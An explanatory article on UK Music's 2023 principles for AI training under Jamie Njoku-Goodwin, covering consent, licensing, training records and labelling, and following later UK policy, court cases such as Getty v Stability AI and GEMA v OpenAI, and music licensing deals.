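# Jamie Njoku-Goodwin and UK Music's principles for AI training: consent, record-keeping, labelling and licensing

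## What Njoku-Goodwin asked for in 2023, and why

Jamie Njoku-Goodwin is a British political adviser who ran UK Music, the umbrella trade body of the British music industry, from September 2020 until 2023. In his last year there, he co-ordinated the industry's response to generative AI, which is software trained on very large numbers of existing works to produce new text, images or music. He asked the government to require developers to get permission before training on music and to keep records of what they used, and to require labels on AI-generated music. He wanted rights owners and developers to negotiate the price privately.

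Before joining UK Music, Njoku-Goodwin was a special adviser (a political appointee who works for a minister) in the culture and health departments. The Independent reported in *UK Music chief Jamie Njoku-Goodwin appointed as PM’s director of strategy* that he was returning to government to work for Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and that his deputy, Tom Kiehl, would run UK Music in the interim. The news came out on 31 August 2023. The London Philharmonic Orchestra's board member profile, *Jamie Njoku-Goodwin OBE*, describes him as a strategic and corporate consultant. His public statements on AI and copyright seem to stop with his departure from UK Music, so the views discussed here are ones he expressed on its behalf while in office.

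That organisation has ten members, and they do not naturally agree. The Musicians' Union, the Ivors Academy (songwriters and composers) and the Featured Artists Coalition speak for people who make music, and managers and producers each have their own body. The BPI and the Association of Independent Music represent record companies, the Music Publishers Association represents publishers, and PPL and PRS for Music collect royalties. When musicians asked politicians to force labels and publishers to change how streaming money is shared, UK Music mostly had to stay out of it, as the trade news service Complete Music Update (2023) recalled when Njoku-Goodwin left. It was easier for UK Music to take a position on AI, because the threat came from outside the industry and every member opposed it.

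### The copyright a reader needs

Copyright gives its owner the right to decide who may copy a work. A recorded track has two copyrights. One covers the song, both music and words, and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the sound recording and usually belongs to a record label. A "rights holder" is whoever controls the relevant right, which in music is often a company. Unless the law makes an exception for that kind of copying, anyone else who wants to copy the work needs a licence, which is permission on agreed terms, normally for money. George Freeman (2023), then science minister, said in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that companies training AI should likewise get permission or a licence unless an exception applies.

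Nobody owns the patterns a model learns, but training still falls under the rule. Software has to copy works to extract patterns from them, and that copying infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception covers it, as SCL, the technology lawyers' society, explained in *UK government issues response to consultation about AI and IP*. Britain has had an exception for this kind of analysis, known as text and data mining, since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. A company training a commercial music generator in Britain therefore had no obvious exception to rely on. Some developers argued that they didn't need a licence because the law allowed the copying in the country where they kept their servers. Complete Music Update's *UK Music sets out priorities for regulation of music-making AI* (2023) described that claim as still untested.

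### The 2022 plan and "music laundering"

On 28 June 2022 the government announced that it would extend the exception to everyone. Under the plan in the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, anyone with lawful access to a work could mine it, even commercially, without asking the owner again. Ministers presented this as a limited change in which owners would still charge for access and control other uses, and would lose only the power to charge extra for mining. Being able to charge for access is some comfort to the publisher of an expensive scientific database, but much less to a songwriter, because lawful access to a song can cost no more than a download.

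Eight days later Njoku-Goodwin wrote to the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries. He said in UK Music's *Music Industry Chiefs Urge Culture Secretary To Ditch “Dangerous and Damaging” Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2022) that the plan would "give the green light to music laundering". In his fullest explanation of the phrase, a year later, he described somebody taking music without permission, running it through an AI system and getting out clean "new" music, much as a criminal cleans stolen money. His example was a film-maker who wants a score by John Williams, trains a system on Williams's music and pays him nothing.

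The laundering comparison was good for campaigning, but it assumes the point in dispute. Launderers start with stolen money, whereas the two sides disagreed about whether a developer who copies a song to extract its patterns has stolen anything. The exception would have made that copying lawful. The Williams example has a similar gap, because the film-maker wants Williams's style, which copyright does not protect. The complaint has to rest on the earlier step, when someone copies the actual music without permission.

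Njoku-Goodwin (2022) made a more practical case in *UK Music Chief Outlines Threat To Music Of Text And Data Mining*, an article he wrote for the Musicians' Union's magazine in December 2022. He complained that the Intellectual Property Office, the agency behind the plan, had published no impact assessment. He also disputed the agency's claim to be following international practice, and pointed to Germany, where rights holders can opt out. He treated the opt-out as a safeguard that the British plan lacked. Seven months later UK Music rejected exceptions even with an opt-out, so its position had hardened, or at least become more explicit.

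Njoku-Goodwin told MPs that the AI sector had not really asked for the exception. The government's consultation gives this some support, since only 13 of the 88 responses favoured a broad exception for any purpose, according to Hayleigh Bosher (2023), an intellectual property lecturer at Brunel University. Yet Freeman told the Commons that large AI and technology firms, as well as researchers, had argued for looser rules. The researchers had a real problem, because for much material on the internet they could not find anyone to ask for permission.

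A House of Lords committee called the plan "misguided", according to *AI and the creative industries* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. On 1 February 2023 Freeman, whose brief then included intellectual property, told MPs that the government would not proceed with it. He added that the proposals had come out after he left his post the previous summer, although the government's press release of 28 June 2022 quotes him, as science minister, supporting them. Pressed on whether the decision was formal policy, he conceded that the government was still seeking other ministers' agreement. He also thought some of the underlying issues were "still worth pursuing". UK Music had won, but without a binding promise, which largely explains why it kept asking for one through 2023.

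### From the committee room to the position paper

On 10 May 2023 Njoku-Goodwin gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which was investigating how to govern AI. The transcript, the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest record of his reasoning, partly because the MPs argued with him.

Njoku-Goodwin began by distinguishing assistive AI from generative AI. He welcomed assistive AI, which the industry already used to detect copyright infringement and study audiences. Generative AI worried him, but he did not want it stopped. If a developer asked for permission and the musician agreed, he did not object to the result. He wanted the law to act at the input stage, when developers copy works and feed them into a system, because chasing infringing tracks after release was like "chasing butterflies in a field". Before the hearing, he had asked UK Music's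 members whether any technology company had approached them for a licence to train on music, and he had no evidence that any had.

Njoku-Goodwin was less persuasive on creativity. Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked how Ed Sheeran, who has listened to old songs, differs from an AI system trained on them. "The former have souls", Njoku-Goodwin replied, admitting that he was being flippant. He then described AI output as a very clever mash-up of what had gone in. Aaron Bell, a Conservative, said this sounded a little like special pleading and doubted that AI was incapable of originality. Njoku-Goodwin repeated all year that "AI generates, never creates", but his case for requiring permission does not depend on this claim, because a developer who copies a recording has copied it whether or not the system's output is original.

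The committee also asked about the open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause in training AI. Njoku-Goodwin did not think it was "as simple as just pressing the pause button". He argued that nobody would now wish the internet had been paused twenty years ago, though he allowed that some uses of AI probably should go more slowly. When asked for a single recommendation, he proposed both building copyright principles into every decision on AI and the creative industries and obliging developers to keep records.

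In June, Njoku-Goodwin set out four demands in *UK Music's Jamie Njoku-Goodwin*, an article for the trade magazine Music Week. He wanted a categorical promise of no new copyright exceptions, an obligation to keep records, labels on AI output, and protection for artists' voices and likenesses. He argued from property rights that the person who makes something may permit or forbid its use, and that it is wrong for anyone else to profit from it against the maker's will. He also tried to embarrass ministers by pointing out that China's draft rules on generative AI already covered intellectual property, records and labels. He thought it would be remarkable if Britain ended up protecting property less than China did.

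The timing was deliberate. The Intellectual Property Office had convened a working group, with UK Music in it, to write a code of practice on copyright and AI, and the government had asked the industry for a clear position. Njoku-Goodwin supplied it in July, in a letter to Lucy Frazer, by then culture secretary. A responsible approach to AI, he wrote, "must be centred on the principle of consent", a line quoted in Complete Music Update's *UK Music sets out proposals for AI regulation in letter to government* (2023). With the letter went a position paper, in which UK Music (2023) set out five principles:

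1. Creators' choice. The creator, or the rights holder the creator has chosen, decides whether and how others may use the work. No copyright exception should override that choice at the input stage, and neither should a compulsory licence, which the law imposes on an owner who cannot refuse.
2. Record-keeping. Developers keep an auditable record of the music they ingest, and rights holders and creators can consult it.
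3. No copyright without human creativity.
4. Labelling. AI-generated music released commercially carries a label that distinguishes it from human work.
5. Personality rights. The government creates a new right protecting the personality and image of songwriters and artists, which UK law does not provide as such.

Creators' choice means that using a work requires consent, and personality rights extend that requirement from the work to the person. Transparency covers both records of what goes into a system and labels on what comes out. Licensing has no separate principle, but once exceptions and compulsory licences are ruled out, a developer who wants to use the music has to negotiate for it.

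The rule against copyright without human creativity fits none of these headings, and UK Music was less sure of it. The rule was not among its four demands in June. In the paper, UK Music admitted that it was difficult to take a definite view at that stage, because nobody could say where a musician's use of AI as a tool ends and AI-generated music begins.

### What UK Music borrowed

Others had asked for much of this before UK Music, which did not claim to be first. In March 2023 the Recording Industry Association of America and more than thirty other groups launched the Human Artistry Campaign, with seven principles on AI and creative work. UK Music joined on 26 April, as Chris Cooke (2023) reported in *UK Music signs up to the Human Artistry Campaign*. The campaign already wanted developers to license and keep records of the works they train on, according to REDEF's *How Should Artists Face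 AI?*. UK Music's position paper quotes the campaign at length to support its own rule on human creativity.

UK Music's position differed from the campaign's in two small but important ways. The campaign opposed new exemptions that let developers exploit creators "without permission or compensation", according to the summary in Record of the Day. A government might have argued that this wording allowed a compulsory licence, which does pay compensation, but UK Music ruled out compulsory licences by name. On voices and likenesses, the campaign called for compliance with state and federal law, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *RIAA and over 30 other groups launch AI campaign to support human creativity*. American performers can often rely on existing rights of that kind, but British performers cannot, so UK Music had to ask for a new right.

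### The principles without their author

In September 2023 Kiehl presented UK Music's manifesto for the coming general election to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Music, an informal group of MPs and peers. *Manifesto For Music* (Dougie Brown, 2024) listed four requests to the next government on AI: labels, no new or extended copyright exceptions, training records, and personality rights. It again omitted the rule on human creativity.

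In May 2024, the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on Music published the results of its own inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and the Music Industry*. Its main proposal was an AI Bill, a single act of Parliament to protect copyright, require labelling and record-keeping, and strengthen personality rights. The report's eight recommendations include all five of UK Music's 2023 principles. This is unsurprising, since UK Music provides the group's secretariat and researched and paid for the report. Its legal adviser also gave evidence at the first hearing. The chair, Kevin Brennan, had questioned Njoku-Goodwin in 2023 and declared then that he was a member of the Musicians' Union, the Ivors Academy and PRS for Music. The report shows that some parliamentarians were willing to endorse UK Music's programme, but it is hardly an independent test of it.

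The APPG on Music made the programme more definite. The position paper had suggested that record-keeping could go into ethical guidelines. With talks on a voluntary code stalled, the group wanted a legal obligation, and thought the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was well placed to supervise it. It also proposed putting labelling under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The five principles had not addressed the problem that a developer can train a model abroad, under looser law, and then sell the service in Britain. The group proposed making compliance with UK copyright law a condition of access to the British market, wherever the training took place. Without some such condition, a British rule on consent would mainly bind companies that chose to train in Britain.

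## Permission and licences before training

To train a music generator, a developer copies recordings on to its own computers, and usually copies them again when converting them into a form the software can process. Where this copying needs permission, the owner can refuse or offer a private contract that sets conditions and a price. Njoku-Goodwin wanted ministers to keep this arrangement, above all the owner's freedom to refuse.

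His example of the film-maker who wants a John Williams score shows how the alternatives differ. Under the exception that ministers planned in 2022, the film-maker could buy the soundtracks and train on them without paying anything more. An opt-out would allow the same thing unless the owner had already objected, which for online music must be done in a form that software can read. Under a compulsory licence, Williams would receive an official rate but could not refuse. India's government proposed a scheme of this kind in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Indian developers could train on anything they had lawfully accessed, and a government agency would collect their payments. An industry-wide tariff would give Williams the same terms as every other composer, even if he thought his music was worth more.

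Njoku-Goodwin objected to the exception, the compulsory licence and the tariff because they take the decision away from the owner. An opt-out lets the owner decide but treats silence as agreement. UK Music later told the government that consent "must be obtained, never assumed".

Greg Clark, who chaired the May 2023 hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked why UK Music did not write a licence itself, since nobody else had. Njoku-Goodwin answered that one person might be "ardently against" training while another was quite happy with it, so neither the government nor a trade body should set the rate. He could have added that a trade body fixing one price for competing record labels might break competition law. But UK Music could have published a model contract with the price left blank, and in his answer he gave no reason against doing so.

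### Human influence and the property argument

An AI developer copies a record, while a songwriter only remembers it. This distinction from copyright law is less striking than Njoku-Goodwin's remark about souls, but it is a better answer. It still does not show why these particular copies should matter in law.

People who favour an exception say that training shouldn't require permission. Copyright doesn't protect methods or general patterns, so a student may study fifty Williams scores to work out how he writes for brass. They see data mining as the same study done faster, with the copies as a by-product. Njoku-Goodwin accepted this reasoning for health data, where he thought mining could be "absolutely transformative", but complained that ministers had included music in a policy designed for something else. He relied on a rather vague contrast between static data and creative work. Competition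 is a stronger reason to treat music differently, because a generated song can take the place of the songs used to train the system.

Njoku-Goodwin rested his case mainly on property rights, which he called a foundation of liberal democracy. But property rights have limits, and copyright has more than most. British law already lets people quote from works, use them in news reporting and make some library copies without permission. Calling music property therefore doesn't settle whether training deserves an exception too, though it means that whoever wants the exception should show what the public would gain from it.

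Requiring permission protects owners from unlicensed copying, but it cannot protect musicians from competition by an AI system that didn't need their music. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, gave the example of a company that pays musicians to record every note on every instrument, then explains to an AI system what goes into a Beatles song. The company would have stolen nothing, but its new songs might still put UK Music's members out of work. Njoku-Goodwin replied that infringement requires an intention to copy, and that developers plainly have one. He was wrong about the law, since a songwriter who copies a tune unconsciously can infringe copyright. He also didn't answer Stringer's point, because the example involves no protected work to copy.

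His other claim, that AI "generates, never creates", looks less convincing now. He told MPs that generative AI would not produce *The Rite of Spring* or "Bohemian Rhapsody", because both broke with the patterns of earlier music. Suno, an American company whose software turns written descriptions into songs, released its sixth generation of models in September 2026. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) describes tools for rewriting single sections, swapping lyrics and building music from a mood, and a version of the model meant for experimental results. These features fall far short of Stravinsky's originality, but AI systems have also produced original results in mathematics since 2023, so it is hard to maintain that software trained on existing work can only rearrange it.

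This doesn't remove the legal need for permission, but the claim about creativity does matter to whether Parliament should change the law. Njoku-Goodwin asked MPs what anyone would gain from AI music, and said he did not normally hear a song and wish there were less humanity in it. If AI can make music that people value, they do gain something, and the case for an exception gets somewhat stronger. The case for paying musicians does too, because they face better competition from systems built with their work.

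### Ten thousand artists

Aaron Bell asked whether 10,000 people whose work was used to train a model should all get a share of the income from a pop song that sounds like none of them. Njoku-Goodwin said that there would be a commercial agreement, which did not directly answer the question. Owners can permit training without receiving a share of what each song earns. They might accept a single fee or a percentage of subscription income, and neither requires tracing which recordings influenced which output. The amounts could be small. If a service divided £1 million a year equally among the 10,000, each would get £100.

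Bell also suspected that developers could find enough old music, or music whose rights had been signed away, to make one minor artist's refusal pointless. Njoku-Goodwin asked, "In which case, why is there even an exception to copyright?" This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot develop without an exception. It does less for the minor artist, who can refuse but has little bargaining power.

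The number of permissions is a harder practical problem. A developer might want to train on 10,000 tracks, each of a different song, where one label owns each recording and four people with different publishers wrote each song. Clearing every share separately would take five permissions a track, or 50,000 in total. In reality companies control many works each, so 100 labels and 200 publishers might hold all the rights.

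| How the developer gets permission | Agreements for songs | Agreements for recordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears every share separately | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Makes one deal with each company | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Takes one collective licence for songs and deals with each label | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The developer also needs every owner of a song to agree. If each of five owners independently refuses one time in twenty, all five agree on only about 77% of tracks (0.95⁵), and the developer loses about 2,300 of the 10,000.

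Collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses on behalf of many rights holders, deals with most of this. Brennan suggested it at the hearing, and Njoku-Goodwin's wording allows it, because a rights holder's "representative or representatives" could make the agreement. Unlike a compulsory licence, it covers only owners who have chosen to let the organisation act for them. But it reduces the number of negotiations by standardising the terms, so a songwriter who wants an individual price has to negotiate alone. Njoku-Goodwin had objected to standardised terms in an industry tariff.

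### Whose permission counts

UK Music's principle of creators' choice allows a company to give consent. Hollywood studios usually own the film scores they commission, so in Njoku-Goodwin's example a studio might be able to license Williams's music for training without asking him.

The Council of Music Makers is an alliance of five bodies for artists, songwriters, musicians, studio producers and managers. Its *Five fundamentals for music and AI* would require each music-maker's explicit consent before training, and would not let a label, publisher or technology company infer it. The council also wants music-makers to share in the income from trained models, and rights holders to disclose which works their AI deals include. All five bodies belong to UK Music, whose members all oppose copyright exceptions, but their agreement on that did not settle who signs the licence.

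The council has a reasonable case, because a musician who signed a record contract in 1995 was not thinking about AI. But its rule would take a lot of work to follow. If each track had four writers, three performers and a producer, 10,000 tracks would need up to 80,000 personal consents on top of the companies' licences. The real number would be lower, since the same people appear on many tracks and a label could ask each person once about a whole catalogue.

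Equity, the performers' union, doubted that individual signatures were enough. Its general secretary, Paul Fleming, told the committee that well over two thirds of its members said they did not understand contracts they had signed. In about a month, the union had dealt with dozens of people who discovered after a recording session that they had signed away rights for AI use. Fleming wanted performers to have a legally enforceable right to proportionate pay, with unions negotiating the amounts. Equity had negotiated payment for Peter Cushing's estate when a *Star Wars* film recreated the dead actor's performance. Fleming admitted the approach works best with companies used to dealing with unions, which games and AI companies are not.

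The American Federation of Musicians is suing Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians involved, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. The union bases its claim on its collective agreement with the labels. If the union is right, the AI companies had permission as UK Music defines it, but the labels paid the musicians nothing for the licences.

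### From a voluntary code to the end of the opt-out

Sir Patrick Vallance, who reviewed technology regulation for the government in early 2023, recommended that the creative and AI industries agree a code of conduct, with legislation only if they failed. Njoku-Goodwin was sure in May that the two industries would reach "some sort of solution". In February 2024 the government conceded that the Intellectual Property Office's working group would not be able to agree an effective voluntary code. Its members disagreed about whether developers needed licences at all.

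Ministers did not legislate then either. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 opened a new consultation on 17 December, with four options:

- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad data mining exception.
- Option 3: create an exception with an opt-out, along with transparency measures.

The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation. Only 3% supported option 3, the ministers' preference, under which rights holders would have to opt out of AI training. Another 10% wanted to leave the law unchanged. Most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many copied or adapted template letters, so the totals reflect how well the creative industries organised as well as how strongly they felt. Their practical objections were still sound. A song may appear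 on dozens of websites that its writers do not control, and nobody could say what should happen if one co-writer opted out and the others did not.

Google supported a modified opt-out. It argued that a model stores "learned relationships" and is not a database of works, and that website owners could already use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should not access. Robots.txt suits a newspaper with its own website better than a songwriter whose music is on other people's websites. OpenAI worried that if owners could opt out at any time, its lawyers would have to check the data again before each training run. Anthropic had defended training in a 2023 submission to the United States Copyright Office, arguing that copying is only an intermediate step towards statistical analysis of material that copyright does not protect.

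Several developers of large models opposed the opt-out and wanted option 2 instead, because they thought the exception would achieve little if opting out were easy. They thereby concede a good deal to Njoku-Goodwin, since they assume that many owners would refuse if they easily could.

Smaller British companies had a better argument. The trade body techUK reported that its smaller members struggled to get data at scale, while a large developer can pay for licences or train in another country. The Startup Coalition added that foreign developers would train on British works whatever copyright owners decided, and that Britain would only lose "the economic upside". A copyright exception would help these companies, but a collective licence at a published price might also help them and would pay the musicians.

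On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out. It would gather more evidence, leave licensing to the market and postpone any copyright reform until it was confident of the results. The announcement did not change the law. UK Music had again blocked an exception, but ministers said they would consider other approaches, so it still did not have the categorical promise that Njoku-Goodwin had asked for in 2023.

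### Training abroad

Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States, where they rely on fair use. This defence allows a court to excuse unlicensed copying after weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. British law is a greater constraint on start-ups that adapt a foreign model using a specialist dataset, because they are less able to move the work overseas.

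Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The court therefore never decided whether unlicensed training infringes copyright.

Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy". The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) explains that Stability had made Stable Diffusion available for download in Britain, which Getty argued amounted to importing an infringing copy. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing copy even though it is intangible. She rejected the claim because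 there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion contained any of Getty's pictures. A Munich court reached a different result in GEMA's case against OpenAI, where the model's output was evidence that it had memorised song lyrics.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without holding an actual copy of the work. The statute gives this some support, because its test is whether making the article in Britain would have infringed copyright. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty would give rights holders a claim against some models trained abroad, but it would not settle whether training in Britain needs a licence. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes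 that the High Court's order expressly records no ruling on that question. A win also might not apply to a music service if the company keeps its model on a foreign server and British customers only use the website.

American judges may therefore do more than British ministers to decide whether developers pay for British songs. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that an AI company's copying of Thomson Reuters material to build training data was not fair use (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The company had built a legal research tool that competed with Thomson Reuters, so the ruling may not apply to music generators, though they also compete with the music they are trained on. All the American music industry's cases against AI companies depend on whether the same defence succeeds, as Cooke (2026) pointed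 out in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* when the industry filed a brief in the authors' and newspapers' case against OpenAI.

### The licensing market since 2023

Njoku-Goodwin knew of no requests for training licences in 2023. Record companies have since signed several such licences, mostly after going to court. The three major labels sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Suno's new models, developed with Warner, BMG and Believe, came out on 9 September 2026. Suno is retiring all its earlier models, as it had agreed with Warner, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026).

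Suno's chief executive said the new models contain no data from Universal or Sony. If so, Suno released a product even though two of the three largest music companies withheld their recordings, which supports Njoku-Goodwin's view that developers can cope with refusals. The deals do less to address the Council of Music Makers' concerns, because the labels decide how to divide the money among artists and ArtistDirect found no disclosure of which artists had consented.

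The licences have not ended the lawsuits either. Warner's own publishing company, Warner Chappell, joined Sony Music Publishing in suing Anthropic in August (Music Business Worldwide, *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit*, 2026). Reservoir, an independent music company, sued Suno and Anthropic in October (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell*, 2026).

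European collecting societies have tried collective licensing. GEMA, which represents songwriters and publishers in Germany, proposed a licence in September 2024 that would give them 30% of a generative AI provider's net income. Its Swedish counterpart, STIM, launched a collective AI licence a year later and signed up the start-up Songfox. A small developer can take a licence like this without negotiating with hundreds of publishers, but it still needs separate permission to train on recordings.

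In Britain, most of the AI licensing market has yet to develop. The BPI, the record companies' trade body, published a survey it had commissioned as *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (May 2026). It found that 77% of respondents thought AI licensing was key to future growth, but only 16% were actively exploring partnerships. Almost all the BPI members surveyed, 97%, called current copyright law a critical enabler of licensing, as one would expect from companies that own copyrights. The low share exploring partnerships is more informative, and it fits the Association of Independent Music's evidence to the government that very few AI developers, and only smaller ones, had approached independent labels. The government could not fully assess the licences already signed because the parties had published so little about them.

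## Records and disclosure of training material

The right to refuse a licence is of little use to a songwriter who cannot find out whether a developer trained on the song anyway. Njoku-Goodwin told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that record-keeping was "absolutely critical". He wanted it to begin immediately because much of the regulation the industry might want later would be impossible unless the records already existed.

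UK Music said that the music used to train a model can be documented only at ingestion, when the developer assembles its training data. Training then turns the files into the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, and nobody can recover a list of songs from those numbers. UK Music's claim is slightly exaggerated, because a developer that keeps its training files can list them afterwards. But a developer that deletes them may not be able to, and a company that builds a product on somebody else's model may never have had them.

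The proposed record would cover both songs and recordings, with identifiers for each. The music industry already has standard codes for both, which help distinguish the many songs that share a title and the dozens of recordings that may exist of one song. UK Music did not say whether creators and rights holders would browse the record freely or ask about one song at a time, and developers' objections depend heavily on the type of access.

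Njoku-Goodwin took a firmer position on record-keeping than UK Music's July position paper did. He told MPs that there had to be an obligation, and he demanded one in his June article too. The July paper said the government "should require" records, but added that this could go into ethical guidelines, which are not binding. UK Music was helping to write a voluntary code at the time, which probably explains the softer wording.

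### What a record would prove

Njoku-Goodwin complained that lawyers in copyright cases argue about whether somebody had heard a song and how often. With a database of training material, he said, "you would just be able to look". The position paper made the same point with Ed Sheeran's court cases. In 2022 the High Court in London found that Sheeran had not copied part of "Shape of You" from Sami Chokri's "Oh Why", deliberately or subconsciously. The two sides had disputed whether he had ever come across Chokri's song. If the defendant were an AI developer, a complete record of its training material would settle that question immediately.

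According to a House of Lords committee report published in March (UK Parliament, 2026), the test in British law is whether someone has copied all or a substantial part of a protected work without permission or an exception. Even with a record showing that a song was used in training, its owner would still have to show that the generated song copies a substantial part of it.

The record also becomes weaker evidence of copying as training sets grow. Sheeran has heard some songs and not others, so evidence that he knew a particular song makes it more likely that he copied it. If a developer trained on almost every commercial recording, its record would link the system equally to any song it was accused of copying, and lawyers would again have to argue about similarity.

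A record is stronger evidence when the owner complains about the training itself, because an entry is close to an admission that the developer copied the file. But the owner also needs to know where the copying happened. Getty dropped its training claim because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, which a list of pictures would not have shown either. In April 2025 DACS and PICSEL, which collect royalties for visual artists, published a fuller model of disclosure developed with a think tank. It includes the region where training took place and the developer's legal basis for using each dataset, neither of which UK Music's proposal mentioned.

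The copyright owner would not need to prove that the developer meant to infringe, despite what Njoku-Goodwin told MPs about intention. Hayleigh Bosher, who gave evidence straight after him, said that "not knowing is not a defence" for start-ups that had never heard of licensing. The same rule applies to anyone who makes a copy. Coran Darling, a technology lawyer at DLA Piper, suspected that most developers who used protected work did so through misunderstanding, but they could still be liable.

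In secondary infringement, the claim Getty was left with, an importer must know or have reason to believe that the model is an infringing copy, as the UK government noted. A training record could help a copyright owner meet this test, since a company that has the record can hardly claim not to know what went into the model. The owner would still have to persuade a court that the model is an infringing copy.

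### When the output is the evidence

Even without training records, a copyright owner can sometimes prove that a model was trained on their work. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court relied on lyrics that the chatbot reproduced. A chatbot does not reproduce a long lyric almost word for word by chance, so the output is good evidence that the model was trained on it. The court held in November 2025 that both the reproduced lyrics and the versions memorised in the model's weights can be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when the Lords committee reported.

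This method only finds works that a model has memorised and can be made to repeat. According to UK Parliament, probing models with targeted prompts takes rights holders time and doesn't always work, and developers now design their systems to avoid reciting. Researchers using specialist techniques have still extracted nearly complete books from some models, but few songwriters could do the same. Lyrics are also easy to check because anyone can compare two sets of words. If a generator plays a tune in another key on different instruments, the owner may need an expert to compare the two.

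Models probably never repeat most of the songs they are trained on, so failure to get a song out of a model is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Records would help most with songs that were used in training but that the model never repeats.

The British Copyright Council, an alliance of rights holders' organisations, has suggested that if a developer does not publish a report on the works it used, a court should presume that it used the claimant's work unless the developer proves otherwise. This would give developers a good reason to keep a list, but it would be harsh on a small firm that had lost its files.

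### One song under three sets of rules

Suppose a British songwriter releases a recording on her own label and owns the copyrights in both the song and the recording. An AI developer's web crawler, a program that automatically collects material from websites, copies the track from a music site. She wants to know whether the developer trained a model on it.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The EU's AI Office issued a template for the summary in July 2025. California has required a "high-level summary of datasets" from developers of generative AI since January 2026. The table compares these two rules, as the UK government described them, with UK Music's proposal.

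| What the songwriter wants to know | UK Music's 2023 proposal | EU summary | California's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use her recording? | Yes | No answer for individual works | No answer for individual works |
| Did it use the song? | Yes, in a separate entry | No answer for individual works | No answer for individual works |
| Where did the file come from? | Not in the proposal | The main public datasets and details of web crawlers | The sources and owners of the datasets |
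| Was there a licence? | Not in the proposal | No answer for individual works | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Where did training take place? | Not in the proposal | Not among the main items | Not among the main items |
| Who can look? | Creators and rights holders | Anyone | Anyone |

The songwriter could use the published summaries to look for her song. If a summary names a public dataset, she may be able to search it for her track. If it just describes a crawler that collected audio from the web, she still knows only that the developer might have her song. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a campaign by rights holders, told the Lords committee that the European summaries lacked the detail to show whether and how developers had used particular works.

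A developer whose system makes only music might also argue that its model is not "general-purpose" and that the European duty doesn't apply. Where the duty does apply, a provider that breaks the rules has risked a fine since 2 August 2026 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK Music asked for much better information but did not propose a penalty.

UK Music later wrongly cited Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act as setting a standard for record-keeping. That provision requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. A company could have such a policy without keeping a list of songs. Article 53(1)(d) is closer to what UK Music wanted, but it does not require an account of individual works either. The EU's voluntary code of practice contains a more detailed form, covering where the data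 came from and how much there was. Developers give the completed form in confidence to regulators and to companies that build on their models, so a songwriter would not see it.

Some European politicians want more. According to London Freelance's *Lords demand respect for copyright*, a draft European Parliament report called for transparency and for compensation where developers had already used work unlawfully. The article was written shortly before the vote expected in March 2026.

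The Chinese example that Njoku-Goodwin liked to use was weaker than he suggested. He told MPs that China's draft rules would make companies respect copyright and keep "adequate databases". The draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in April 2023, barred training material that infringed intellectual property and allowed officials to demand a description of the sources and amount of training data. The final rules, which took effect that August, still forbid developers to infringe intellectual property and let officials ask about the sources of training data. Neither version gives musicians the right to consult a list of songs, which UK Music was asking Britain for.

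### Cost, secrecy and small firms

Roxanne Carter of Google told the Lords committee that a list of every web address used in training would be "too vast, even for Google". Copyright in Britain does not require registration, so developers have no official register to check. The ownership information attached to files is often poor, and a single item may contain several works with different owners. Developers also told the government that they do not use everything they collect.

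These difficulties are serious for a model trained on much of the internet, but less serious for music. A developer can record that it used a track without knowing who owns it. It could store an audio fingerprint, the kind of digital summary that music-recognition apps use, and a record label could submit its own recordings for matching. This would work less well for songs than for recordings, because the fingerprint of one recording may not match a cover version.

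Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data. He told the committee that disclosure would need "no extra process", since developers usually keep detailed records already. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property lawyer at the University of Sussex, thought developers could feasibly record their data sources, but that disclosing every web page or file would be technically demanding. A minority of techUK members accepted that well-designed rules might not cost too much.

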